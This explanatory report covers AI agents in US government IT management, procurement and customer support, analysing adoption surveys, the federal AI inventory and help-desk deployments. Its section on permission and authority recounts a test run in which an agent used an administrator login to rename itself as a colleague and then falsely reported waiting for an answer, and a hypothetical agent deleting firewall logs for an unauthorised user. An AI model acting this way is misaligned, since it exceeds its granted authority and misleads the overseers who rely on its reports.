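# AI agents in IT management, procurement and customer support in government and critical infrastructure: adoption and risks

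## What an AI agent does that a chatbot or a script does not

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose its own steps towards a goal, and carries them out through other software. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and on its own it can only write. An agent can also query a database, send an email, change a user's settings or start a payment. Government agencies and infrastructure companies have begun to use agents for IT management (the help desk, software updates, repairs), procurement (buying goods and services) and customer support (answering the public and acting on its requests).

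Critical infrastructure means the facilities and networks whose loss would quickly endanger public safety, the economy or national security. Electricity, water, telecoms and transport are the usual examples, though each country draws up its own list. The companies that run them use office IT to handle information such as email, personnel files, invoices and customer accounts, and operational technology (OT) to monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, switches and turbines. A fault in office IT mostly wastes time or money, or exposes private data, and staff can often restore the file or reverse the booking. A wrong command in OT can cut the power to a district or put too much chlorine in the water, and restoring a backup does not undo the harm. An engineer's office account may also open a remote connection to the control network, so the two are not fully separate.

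### The parts of an agent

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that the term still lacks a widely accepted definition. It quotes OpenAI, which defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which defines them as systems where the model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's definition would also cover much ordinary automation. Anthropic's is more useful because it depends on whether the model chooses the steps.

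Six cyber security agencies took a similar line in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the directorate wrote with two US agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the guidance on 1 May. In the six agencies' definition an agent relies on an AI model to interpret a situation, make decisions and take actions, and it pursues objectives that nobody has spelled out in full. From their account one can list six parts:

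- The model, which picks the next action.
- A goal, such as the agencies' own example, "minimise downtime for this server".
- Tools, meaning the other programs that the agent can use. A request to one of them is a tool call.
- Memory: earlier results, notes, the history of a case.
- Permissions, which set what the agent can technically read or change.
- A trigger, the condition on which the agent starts. It may be a new help-desk ticket or an alarm at three in the morning, so an agent can begin work without anyone typing a request.

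These parts run in a loop. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened, and writes a tool call. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the record. The model then reads the updated record and writes the next call, until the job is done or the agent hands it to a person. The model does not execute calls itself, so an organisation can place its controls in the software between the model and the tools.

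### One locked account, three systems

In a hypothetical but everyday case, an employee changes her password, and an hour later she cannot sign in. Her old phone kept submitting the old password, and the system locked the account after ten wrong attempts.

Scripted automation, also known as robotic process automation, is software that repeats steps a person fixed in advance. For example, when an employee presses "unlock my account" on a web page, the script sends a code to her registered number, checks the code she enters, unlocks the account and records the unlock in a log. If her phone locks the account again twenty minutes later, the script repeats the same steps each time she asks. If her registered number is out of date, the script stops with an error and she has to call the help desk.

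A chatbot answers in conversation but changes nothing in other systems. If a user locked out of her account describes the problem, the chatbot explains the lockout rule, lists common causes (perhaps including an old password saved on her phone) and links to the unlock page. Even if the diagnosis is correct, the account stays locked until she or a technician unlocks it.

An agent starts when her ticket arrives, and might proceed like this:

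1. It looks up her account in the staff directory and finds the lock.
2. It searches the sign-in log and finds a wrong attempt every minute, all from one phone registered to her.
3. It has the identity system send her a code, and she confirms it.
4. It lifts the lock.
5. It checks the log again, finds the wrong attempts still coming in, and disconnects the old phone from the mail system.
6. It writes to tell her which setting to change on the phone, and closes the ticket.

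No one wrote that sequence down beforehand. Had the log shown attempts from an unknown computer abroad, the same agent with the same goal should have left the lock in place and passed the case to the security team, which is called escalation. Because the agent chooses its own steps, it can deal with causes that no programmer foresaw, but it can also make unforeseen mistakes, such as disconnecting the wrong phone. Its mistakes are also harder to reproduce. A script with a bug fails the same way every time, but an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, according to a warning from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

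### Cases near the border

A procurement office might run a script that sends each invoice to a language model once, asks for the supplier, date and amount, and copies the reply into a spreadsheet. Anthropic, in an engineering post of December 2024, classed systems like this as workflows, in which models and tools follow paths that programmers laid down in code. The script would not be an agent even if it made ten model calls per invoice. It would become one if the model could respond to an odd invoice by searching the contract register or writing to the supplier. Some systems fall in between, such as a script that lets the model choose between two fixed branches. Lassiter and Bent account for such cases by treating agent-like behaviour as a matter of degree, along five dimensions that include autonomy. A system that is not an agent can still be unsafe. If the spreadsheet feeds the payment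 system, a misread amount becomes a wrong payment.

A caller may hear the same voice from a phone menu, a chatbot and an agent. A menu that understands speech but only sends the caller who says "my bill is wrong" to the billing queue is not an agent, because its options are as fixed as those of a menu operated by key presses. A voice system that answers questions about tariffs is a chatbot. A system that looks up the bill, finds a double charge and issues a credit, in an order it works out during the call, is an agent.

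Some products sold as agents have changed only in name. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, used the phrase "agent washing" for vendors who rebrand assistants, chatbots and scripted automation as agents. It estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real. The market has changed since then, but buyers still have difficulty telling agents from rebranded products. A buyer can ask for the list of tools and permissions, and for the logs of several jobs. If the order of tool calls never varies with what the product finds, the product is a script.

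### Four degrees of delegation

How much an organisation hands over is a separate matter from whether the system is an agent. Four degrees cover most cases:

| Degree | What happens | In the lockout case |
|---|---|---|
| Looks things up | The agent reads and changes nothing | It searches the sign-in log |
| Drafts | The agent prepares something and a person carries it out | It writes the reply, and a technician sends it |
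| Acts after approval | The agent carries out the action once a person agrees | It disconnects the phone after a technician clicks "approve" |
| Acts alone | The agent carries out the action without asking | It lifts the lock |

The third degree is prior approval, known as "human in the loop". The fourth usually comes with supervision by exception, or "human on the loop", in which the agent acts and a person sees only the cases that a rule has flagged.

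Each action has its own degree. As the right-hand column shows, an agent can act at all four degrees while handling a single ticket, so saying that an agency "keeps a human in the loop" means little without specifying for which actions. The six agencies advise organisations to sort an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to set approval requirements accordingly. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

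US federal managers describe their rules in similar terms. Government Executive's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* reports on a survey of more than 200 technology executives by Market Connections, paid for by ServiceNow, which sells agent software. For data on national security, critical infrastructure and emergencies, 79% said their agencies required approval of every action. For benefits claims and agency finances, 78% said approval was required only for high-risk actions. These answers describe policy and don't show what the software does in practice.

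Older scales grade the system as a whole. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The best-known scale for AI agents, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent turns to the user only in specified risky situations, so it takes some actions alone and others only after approval. To judge a particular deployment, it is therefore better to grade each action than the whole system.

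Feng and colleagues argue that how many tools and systems an agent can use and how much it does without its user are separate design choices, and that neither follows from how capable the model is. A developer can let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run all day unsupervised, or require a very capable agent to ask before every click.

### Permission and authority

An agent's permissions are what a system allows it to read or change, while its authority is what the organisation or the law entitles it, or the official it acts for, to decide. The help-desk agent may have permission to unlock every account in the directory, including the finance director's, but authority to unlock only those of ordinary staff whose identity it has confirmed. The software enforces the agent's permissions, but it does not enforce the limits of its authority unless someone has built a check for them.

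*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) recounts a test run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent was signed in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. The administrator login permitted the renaming, but nothing in the task authorised it. The six agencies describe a similar hypothetical case, in which an update agent has permission to delete firewall logs and does so for a user who had no right to request the deletion.

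The standard remedy, though a partial one, is least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs. A directory can restrict an agent to unlocking accounts in one department, but it cannot easily enforce conditions such as "only if the caller is the employee" or "only if the purchase is necessary". Much of an official's authority depends on such conditions.

### Reliability over many steps

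Agents do jobs in many steps, so small error rates compound. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability p^n. At 98% per step, a 20-step job succeeds about 67% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require each step to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

The formula rests on two assumptions, that nothing repairs an error and that errors are independent. Both are often false.

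Agents repair some of their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made in web and desktop tasks and found that the agents recovered from 725 without help, often within a few steps. They conclude that recovery can help an agent complete a task, though easier tasks may explain part of the link, and several of the models were at least a year old at the time of the study. Repair can have a large effect. In a hypothetical calculation by Wang and colleagues, every step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an existing error has a 5% chance per step of becoming a permanent failure. About one run in ten gets through 100 steps without permanent failure if there is no repair, compared with about six in ten if an error has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step.

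The same researchers' data on real runs are less reassuring. They collected 95 failed runs and had a language model annotate each one. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes, but it does show that they can fail to correct an error even when the record contains evidence against it.

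Even when no errors are repaired, dependence between them can greatly change the chance that a whole task succeeds. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 60% if no run ever contains more than one error, and 98% if the errors all fall in the same runs, say because the directory was down. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula that multiplies the steps' success rates, using chains of up to 20 linked subtasks in simulated business systems. The paper comes from Postman, a company that sells tools for connecting software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks on average when given them individually. The formula predicts a success rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, but the model achieved 72.7%.

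Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. A model that completes the early part of a chain tends to complete the later part, so failures cluster. The grading also covered only the final result and the earlier steps on which it depended. A typical successful run on the longest chains took 14 tool calls for 20 nominal subtasks, so the effective n was smaller than the nominal one. The gap therefore overstates how wrong the formula is.

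*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, attributes to poor recovery the fact that success rates fall faster with task length than a constant error rate would predict. Poor recovery alone cannot explain this. If an agent has the same independent probability p of getting each step right, it still completes n steps with probability p^n even if it never repairs a mistake. Its success rate can fall faster than that only if the steps get harder as the task goes on. By contrast, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system named MAKER completed a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake. The error rate per move stayed remarkably stable as the puzzle grew, but every move in the puzzle follows the same few rules, and help-desk tickets are seldom so uniform.

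In office work, the consequences of an agent's error depend largely on whether it can undo the step. It can repeat a log search or relock an account it unlocked by mistake, though a stranger may have used the account in the meantime, but it cannot unsend an email. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs.

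## How many agencies and operators use agents, and what the counts measure

In 2026, estimates of the share of US government organisations using AI agents ranged from 15% to 82%. The estimates come from three surveys that each counted something different, and each survey had a sponsor that sells software or consulting to government. The federal government also publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. Anyone can look up its named entries, but the inventory covers all kinds of AI, and agencies can leave out the details of much routine IT work.

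### Why the surveys disagree

The highest figure comes from Salesforce's *The Rise of the Agentic Government*. Salesforce sells agent software, and the research firm IDC ran the survey for the company. The middle figure comes from MeriTalk, a publisher that covers federal IT, and ICF, a consulting and technology company. The lowest comes from the Market Connections survey for ServiceNow. Government Executive also reported that survey's findings on approval rules.

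| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC for Salesforce | 118 federal, state and local leaders | The organisation has "already adopted AI agents" | 82% |
| MeriTalk and ICF | 100 federal IT decision-makers, some in defence and national security | Agents in at least one production or operational workflow | 45% |
| Market Connections for ServiceNow | More than 200 federal technology executives | The agency is implementing agents or has finished doing so | 15% |

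Most of the gap between the surveys probably comes from differences in their questions. Small samples do not explain it. If each sample were random, the margins of error would be about 7 points either side of 82%, 10 points around 45% and 5 points around 15%, so the three ranges would not overlap. Surveys of this kind seldom use random samples, so the real uncertainty is larger than these margins.

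Salesforce does not define "adopted", so a respondent could reasonably say yes because one team is trying out an agent or because the agency has bought licences. MeriTalk's question specified a production or operational workflow and offered exploring or piloting as a separate answer, which another 34% chose. In the Market Connections survey, 53% were exploring agents or planning pilots, and 6% were not yet considering them. Adding the early stages to the later ones gives 79% for MeriTalk and 68% for Market Connections, much closer to IDC's 82%. It looks as though most respondents in all three surveys work somewhere that is doing something with agents, and the surveys differ in how much of that activity they count.

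Surveys that count planned and current use of AI together can make adoption look higher than it is. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* reports a Google survey of 250 federal IT staff in which nearly 90% said their agencies were using AI or planning to. That figure would include staff whose agencies had plans but no AI in use.

This still leaves 45% against 15% on what sounds like the same measure, and the wording may again explain the gap. One small workflow anywhere in the organisation is enough for a yes in MeriTalk's survey, whereas "implementing" suggests a programme across the agency, so an official with one agent running in one office might well answer "exploring". Respondents also had to decide for themselves what an agent is. Salesforce describes "autonomous digital workers that can reason and take action", which a vendor could say of many chatbots,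 and the relabelling that Gartner called agent washing makes it easier for respondents to count such products as agents.

Only 10% of MeriTalk's 100 respondents considered agents operationally relevant to their organisations today. At least 35 of the 45 with an agent in production therefore did not, most likely because their agents handle few or peripheral workflows. This suggests that the 45% figure includes a lot of minor use. In the same survey, 85% expected agents to become critical or very important within three years, but the respondents' job is to bring the technology in, which may bias their forecast.

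#### Respondents are not agencies

The percentages are shares of respondents, and several respondents can work for the same agency. For example, ICF's *AI Impact at Scale*, which covered all AI and not only agents, reports a Market Connections survey of 200 federal civilian staff in March 2026. They came from 18 departments and agencies, and 28 of them (14%) worked at Health and Human Services. If all 28 knew of the same agent, that one agent would produce 28 positive answers. The percentages can also understate how many agents are in use, because an organisation with two hundred agents counts no more than an organisation with one.

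The results also depend on who was surveyed. In the IDC survey, 97.5% of respondents were key decision-makers on AI or belonged to the team leading its adoption. They know what their agency has bought, but they also have an interest in reporting progress, and 60% of them believed they were ahead of the private sector. IDC also included state and local leaders, whom the other two surveys left out, and Salesforce does not publish separate results for each level of government.

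The lower figures flatter the technology less, but they are not necessarily more reliable, because all three sponsors led with a finding that suits their business. Salesforce, which wants agencies to buy agents, stressed how many already have them. ServiceNow stressed that oversight lags behind, and its federal technology chief recommended an "AI control tower" for applying policies and controls. MeriTalk and ICF reported that 91% of respondents expected redesigning workflows, which is work for consultants, to be harder than deploying the technology. These interests don't make the answers false, but they do affect which questions the sponsors ask and which answers they put in the press release.

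MeriTalk asked the most relevant question about production use, meaning use in real operations rather than a trial. Its 45% figure is best read as the share of federal IT decision-makers who know of at least one system in production that they would call an agent.

### The federal inventory

US federal agencies must list their AI uses every year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. OMB publishes the combined list. An entry may be an image classifier, a fraud model, a chatbot or an agent, so the total is not directly comparable with the survey percentages. The list is still a useful check on them because agencies must name each use and give its stage.

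The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were in pilot or pre-deployment. The full breakdown is in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's file:

| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment (in development or being bought) | 1,479 |
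| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| No stage given (the remainder) | 338 |

The first two rows make up 59% of the 3,273 entries that list a stage, which matches the Brookings figure. Even if every entry without a stage were in operation, the government would have had fewer than 1,400 deployed AI uses of any kind. Press coverage sometimes treats all entries as deployed uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 447 "active" uses at Health and Human Services, but 447 is the department's total number of entries at all stages.

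The uses are also unevenly spread across agencies. Brookings calculated an average of 211 entries per large agency, 48 per midsize agency and five per small agency. Five agencies account for just over half the list. A survey that draws most of its respondents from the biggest departments will therefore overstate how common AI is across government.

These stages describe the end of 2025, and many will have changed since. ICF's respondents reported an average of 6.7 months from concept to prototype and another 10.35 months from prototype to production. (ICF's introduction gives "10–17 months" for the second step alone, but 17 is roughly the sum of both.) At that pace, a prototype finished in December 2025 would reach production around the start of November 2026. Nearly a third of respondents reported 13 months or longer, and some pilots never reach production.

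AI Analytics still used OMB's 2025 edition when it rebuilt its register on 20 August 2026. NASA's *AI Inventory* refers to a list that the agency submitted "for 2026", but this may be the 2025 edition, which agencies had to post by 28 January 2026.

### Why one increase became two

News outlets reported the growth from 2024 to 2025 as either about 70% or 105% because they used the same total for 2025 but different totals for 2024.

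OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies as of 17 December 2024. That was one day after the deadline for submissions, and OMB announced that it would process updates on a rolling basis. Late filings raised the total to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, the figure given in FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The two calculations are:

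- 3,611 ÷ 1,757 = 2.06, a rise of about 105%
- 3,611 ÷ 2,133 = 1.69, a rise of about 69%

The second comparison is the fair one because it compares two completed lists. Government Executive used the first, and later repeated in its article on the Market Connections survey that AI use had "more than doubled". Global Government Forum also reported the doubling in the headline of its article on the inventory.

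Even the 69% rise in entries overstates the growth in use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and actual use had not changed much, and that it had begun to include previously unreported research and development projects. NASA accounted for 407 of the 1,478 additional entries. Excluding NASA, the government count rose 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186.

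The Department of Energy's numbers also fluctuate. Its list grew in 2023 after a clarification of what counted as research and development, shrank in 2024, and then more than quadrupled to 340 in 2025. FedScoop does not explain the latest increase, so part of it may be real. Without Energy and NASA, growth falls to about 40%.

Agencies that file for the first time also raise the total, even if they were already using AI. Brookings counted nine first-time filers in 2025. The Small Business Administration had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool against fraud in pandemic loans, but it published its first inventory only in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. It had drawn up an internal list of 21 uses in 2024.

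FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, whether better reporting or new uses explained the rise. She answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." That seems right. Most agencies reported more uses than the year before, which would be odd if nothing had changed, but no one can calculate from these lists how fast actual use grew, let alone the use of agents.

### What agencies do not have to itemise

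The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies file no inventory. Other agencies may omit AI in national security systems and most basic or applied research. According to Brookings, the lists also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office the Trump administration set up in 2025. MeriTalk's sample included defence and national security staff, so part of its 45% refers to organisations that the inventory does not cover.

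OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets an agency report 20 common uses of commercial products collectively, by certifying that it has them. The list includes IT management uses such as managing and prioritising internal help-desk tickets, managing or implementing security controls, and generating code. An agency needs to mention each use only once, even if it appears in many offices. High-impact AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety, still needs its own entry.

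Two agencies can report the same off-the-shelf ticket-sorting feature in the same line, even if one uses it for every ticket in forty offices and the other is trying it out in a single office. An agent that also unlocks accounts arguably does more than manage and prioritise tickets, and OMB tells agencies to err on the side of inclusion when they are unsure whether to report something. But the guidance doesn't distinguish between sorting a ticket and acting on it, and a busy IT office has little reason to do so itself.

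Some agencies volunteer more information. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, comes with a second spreadsheet that estimates the number of licences in each collective category. Licence counts measure how many people could use a product, but not what it does for them.

The exemption affects the three functions unequally. The 20 common uses include drafting documents but not purchasing or answering the public. Agencies therefore have to list a call-centre system individually, though they could have reported it collectively if it served their own staff. The inventory probably understates IT management relative to customer support.

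#### How many entries are agents

The "AI Classification" field on OMB's form, which agencies fill in by choosing from a list, might identify agents. Brookings, FedScoop, Government Executive and AI Analytics examined the 2025 data, but none reports how many entries are agentic. AI Analytics sorts the entries only by agency, stage and topic.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Generative AI is a broader category than agents. It covers any system that produces text, images or other content, including chatbots and drafting tools.

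A count of entries labelled agentic would need care because agencies report their tools inconsistently. Brookings found that some agencies listed the same tool several times for different offices, with a different AI classification each time. Some listed statistical programming languages such as R as separate AI uses, while others did not. Entry names also give little indication of whether a tool is an agent. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists a "VoiceBot for Call Center Modernization", which could be a speech menu, a chatbot or an agent. It also lists a security product with "Automated Enforcement", which presumably acts on its own but may contain no language model.

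Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. This chatbot figure specifies both the kind of product and a minimum scale, while none of the three agent surveys specifies both.

### Infrastructure operators and other countries

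All these figures cover government bodies in the United States. They are not a basis for estimating adoption in the UK, Australia, Singapore or the EU, where public services are structured differently and have different reporting rules.

The counts also do not measure adoption among infrastructure operators. The federal inventory includes only operators that are federal bodies, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company that filed in 2024. It excludes private power and telecoms companies and city water departments. The 2025 edition has 131 entries under energy and environment and 79 under transportation, but these are federal agencies' own uses, and an entry from a regulator or a research laboratory does not show what operators use in their control rooms. The IDC survey included local governments, some of which operate water systems, but the published results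 do not report those governments separately.

Surveys of operators would also need to distinguish agents connected to operational technology from other agents. Otherwise, a utility that uses an agent to sort invoices and a utility that lets one change pump settings would both report only that they had adopted agents.

### IT, procurement and customer support compared

IT management is the furthest along by every available measure, though most of the measures cover AI in general:

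| Measure | IT management | Procurement | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entries, 2025 (AI Analytics) | 394 for IT, 53 for cybersecurity | 90, including financial management | 150 for service delivery, 56 for benefits processing |
| Federal staff reporting AI in the function, March 2026 (ICF, approximate reading of a chart) | 58% | 29% | 26% |

These categories only roughly match the three functions. "Service delivery" may include systems that never deal with the public, and "IT" may include software development. About a fifth of all entries fall outside the 12 topics that AI Analytics lists, and FedScoop notes that agencies often left the topic blank. IT still leads by a wide margin in both rows, even though the collective-reporting rule removes some of its entries from the first row.

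MeriTalk's survey has the only comparison specific to agents. Respondents who were using, exploring or piloting agents most often reported benefits in software development, testing or code review (62%), data validation (57%), compliance paperwork (56%), and detecting, investigating or responding to cyber threats (56%). The benefits MeriTalk highlights do not include purchasing or public enquiries. However, the respondents were IT decision-makers, who may know their own department best.

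Procurement and customer support are hard to rank. The inventory has more entries for service delivery than for procurement and finance, while ICF's survey has procurement slightly ahead, but the difference is too small to be meaningful with 200 respondents. The published totals are not broken down by both topic and stage, so they don't show which function has more uses in operation and which has more planned. They also can't be compared with 2024 to find a trend, because that year's inventory used different categories, the largest of which was a catch-all called "mission enabling".

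Procurement also affects IT management and customer support, since agencies have to buy most of what they deploy. In ICF's survey, 57% of respondents named procurement among the stages that delay AI most, ahead of data readiness (49%) and workforce skills (46%).

### What a sound count would record

A yes-or-no question about adoption cannot distinguish an agent that drafts replies from one that spends money. A count that could do so would have one entry for each kind of action an agent takes, with four facts about it. Two invented help-desk agents show the difference:

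| What to record | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Unlocks staff accounts | Unlocks staff accounts |
| Permission | One department's accounts | Every account in the directory |
| Approval rule | A technician approves each unlock | The agent acts alone, and staff see flagged cases |
| Volume | 40 a month | 30,000 a month |

All three surveys would count A and B as one yes each. The federal inventory would give each one line, or include it in a shared one. Yet B's agent can reach the finance director's account without anyone's approval. At an error rate of one in a thousand, B's agent would make about 30 wrong unlocks a month, while A's would make about one every two years, and the technician would have a chance to stop it.

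OMB's form partly covers the first row, because it includes a description of the system's outputs. It has no field for permissions, the approval rule or volume. Volume would be more informative alongside the number of cases the agent passed to a person and the number of actions that staff later reversed.

Much of this information should already exist. Almost 90% of respondents in the Market Connections survey said that their agencies required logs and audit trails for every action an agent takes. An agency with complete logs could fill in the action and volume rows by counting entries, and copy the permissions from the agent's account settings. The approval rule is the only item someone would have to write down, and in MeriTalk's survey only 35% of respondents had defined rules for human review or escalation.

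## Agents in IT management: help desks, patching and system repair

US federal bodies report more AI in IT management than in procurement or customer support, but most of the IT deployments with published results only answer questions. Agents that change accounts, install updates or repair servers appear mainly in plans, trials and product announcements. The table lists six kinds of IT work, roughly in order of how much damage a mistake can do, and suggests a cautious way to divide each between agents and staff, though agencies differ in how they divide the work.

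| Work | What the agent reads | What it may change | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk tickets | The ticket, manuals, the device's history | The ticket's category, priority and status | Closing a ticket when the user says the problem remains |
| Access | The request, the staff directory, job roles | Passwords, group memberships, software licences | Access to sensitive systems |
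| Updates | Lists of known flaws, the inventory of devices | Installed software, restart times | Release to all devices after a trial on a few |
| Outages | Alerts, logs, recent changes | Settings, running programs, servers | Changes that are hard to undo or affect shared systems |
| Old code | Program code, documentation, test results | A copy of the code | Putting the new version into use |
| Security alerts | Sign-in logs, suspicious files, network traffic | Which devices and accounts stay connected | Cutting off a server or a whole office |

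### Help-desk tickets

The most precise government figures come from the US Army. *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration* (Deegan, 2026) describes an AI help desk for the software that tracks the Army's budget and supplies. The Army added it to the budget system in January 2026 and to two related systems in March and April. The average time to resolve a problem with the budget system fell from one business day before the launch to 0.71 days by March. Users had more than 6,800 exchanges with the AI over the period.

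These are the Army's own figures, and Deegan works for one of its contractors. He describes a chatbot that finds answers in manuals and other documents. He also mentions automating "routine fixes", but gives no example of one that the AI carries out itself.

The 29% drop is hard to interpret without knowing what the Army counted. If questions answered by the chatbot count as resolved cases, the chatbot could bring the average down to 0.71 days by instantly answering 29% of cases, even if the human analysts were no faster than before. If those questions never become tickets, the analysts are left with the harder problems, and a drop would be more impressive. The Army is also aiming for at least 20% fewer tickets, a target it could meet partly because users gave up. Counting how many people ask again about the same problem within a week would help distinguish problems the chatbot solved from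 those users gave up on.

The Air Force has had two virtual assistants. Hanscom Air Force Base's *Enhancing DAF IT support through AI Innovation* describes the older one, which could look up a broken laptop's software and recent history, suggest a fix, offer a new device or book a technician. By January 2025 the service desk had handled more than 81,000 calls, 73,000 tickets and about 1,500 chats, so chat made up about 1% of the total. In 2026 the Air Force announced a replacement called EVA, which runs on a language model. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Embracing the Future of IT Support*, EVA gives instant answers and passes users to a technician when it can't help. The announcement includes no results and mentions no action that EVA can take on a user's account or device, so going by the published descriptions, the older assistant had more tools.

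The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the largest internal help desk in government, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Backs the Largest Internal Help Desk in Government*. The help desk processes more than two million requests a year "with the help of automation and AI", a phrase that could cover anything from a script that resets passwords to an agent that repairs laptops. In September 2026, the department was still preparing a larger purchase. ExecutiveGov's *VA Seeks Input on Enterprise AI Support Services* (2026) reports that the VA asked companies how they would support an AI product that it planned to buy separately. The work would include help-desk, identity and security functions, and a small team to build custom agents.

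VA has also awarded Salesforce a three-year, $1.6 billion agreement to deploy agents, according to FedTech's *How Agentic AI in Government Can Transform Federal Operations* (2026). In the article, a Salesforce executive describes mostly future uses in patient care, services to veterans and paperwork. The article also covers the Department of Labor's agent, which takes enquiries from the public and does no IT work.

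#### The State Department's project

The State Department has the clearest plan for help-desk agents. In February 2026 its chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, announced that the department would roll out agents. FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’* noted that the department's 2025 inventory did not explicitly list any at that point. In April another official still spoke of "an exploration stage", according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026), and a funded project began in July.

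*New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reports that the project will receive $17.3 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances IT projects across federal agencies. The project covers help-desk work, research and scenario planning, and tools that let employees build their own agents. The fund expects it to save more than 100,000 hours a year once everything is running. It values the saved time at about $15 million in the first year and $20 million in the second.

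Those projections are hard to reconcile. If the project saves 100,000 hours in the second year, $20 million works out to $200 an hour, or more than $400,000 for a full-time year, which is far more than a help-desk technician costs. Either the fund expects the project to save well over 100,000 hours, or it puts a very high value on some of them.

The fund also promises that a person will review every automated decision. The time spent on review should be subtracted from the savings, and it depends on how thorough the review is. At VA's volume of two million requests a year, one minute of review per request would take about 33,000 hours, or 16 full-time staff. Five minutes per request would take 80 staff. A technician can confirm in one minute that the agent unlocked the right account, but probably can't check a network diagnosis that quickly.

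#### Vendors' figures

Vendors report more dramatic results, but these are less informative. Fortune (2026) reported in May that ServiceNow's internal agent was resolving IT service-desk cases 99% faster than human staff, so a case that takes a person an hour would take the agent 36 seconds. But a case handled by staff may spend most of its time in a queue, so an agent that starts immediately would look very fast even if it worked at human speed. The figure also doesn't measure how many cases the agent solved or how many were reopened.

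Fortune's other two examples are Docusign and Honeywell. Docusign aims to resolve 90% of IT tickets without staff. Honeywell says its assistant has eliminated most service-desk conversations, but that does not show that users' problems were fixed.

### Granting access

A misfiled ticket usually causes a delay, but a wrongly granted permission can go unnoticed for years. By the time it is revoked, someone may already have used it to read or copy data.

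WashingtonExec (2026) reported in March that ServiceNow's agent for US agencies could handle password resets, software access and network troubleshooting, and would pass cases to staff when necessary. Only selected customers had it then, and ServiceNow expected a general release in the second quarter of the year. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, had already agreed discounts on ServiceNow products in September 2025 and advertised "thousands of out-of-the-box AI agents" (GSA, 2025). These announcements show only what agencies can buy, and no agency mentioned here has published an error rate for an agent that grants access.

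An agent can grant access that suits an employee's new job but is dangerous in combination with the access she already has. Suppose an employee moves from the payments office to the audit office and asks for access to the audit files. The agent looks up her new job, finds that auditors have this access and grants it. If nobody removes her old access, she can now both approve payments and audit them. A busy manager approving the request may not notice the problem either. A rule in the access system that forbids anyone from holding both permissions would prevent this, whatever the agent or the manager concluded.

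The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that no agent should be able to change its own privileges, and that organisations log and regularly audit every change of privilege. Most agents are unlikely to change their own privileges, but an access agent's job is to edit permissions, and it can edit its own unless someone excludes its account from those it manages.

### Installing updates

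Organisations have long used scripts to install software updates. An agent could also make some of the decisions about those updates. It might compare a list of newly discovered flaws with the inventory of devices, read in the release notes that an update conflicts with a certain printer driver, and delay it on the affected machines while updating the rest.

There is little evidence of government agents doing this in production. In FedScoop's *VA website gets a redesign with more AI-friendly updates coming*, Zack Schwartz, a senior VA technology official, says too many of the department's security tools make too little use of AI. He calls using AI to drive security work and patching "a big leap forward", but gives no figures and does not specify whether the AI installs updates or only helps staff choose them.

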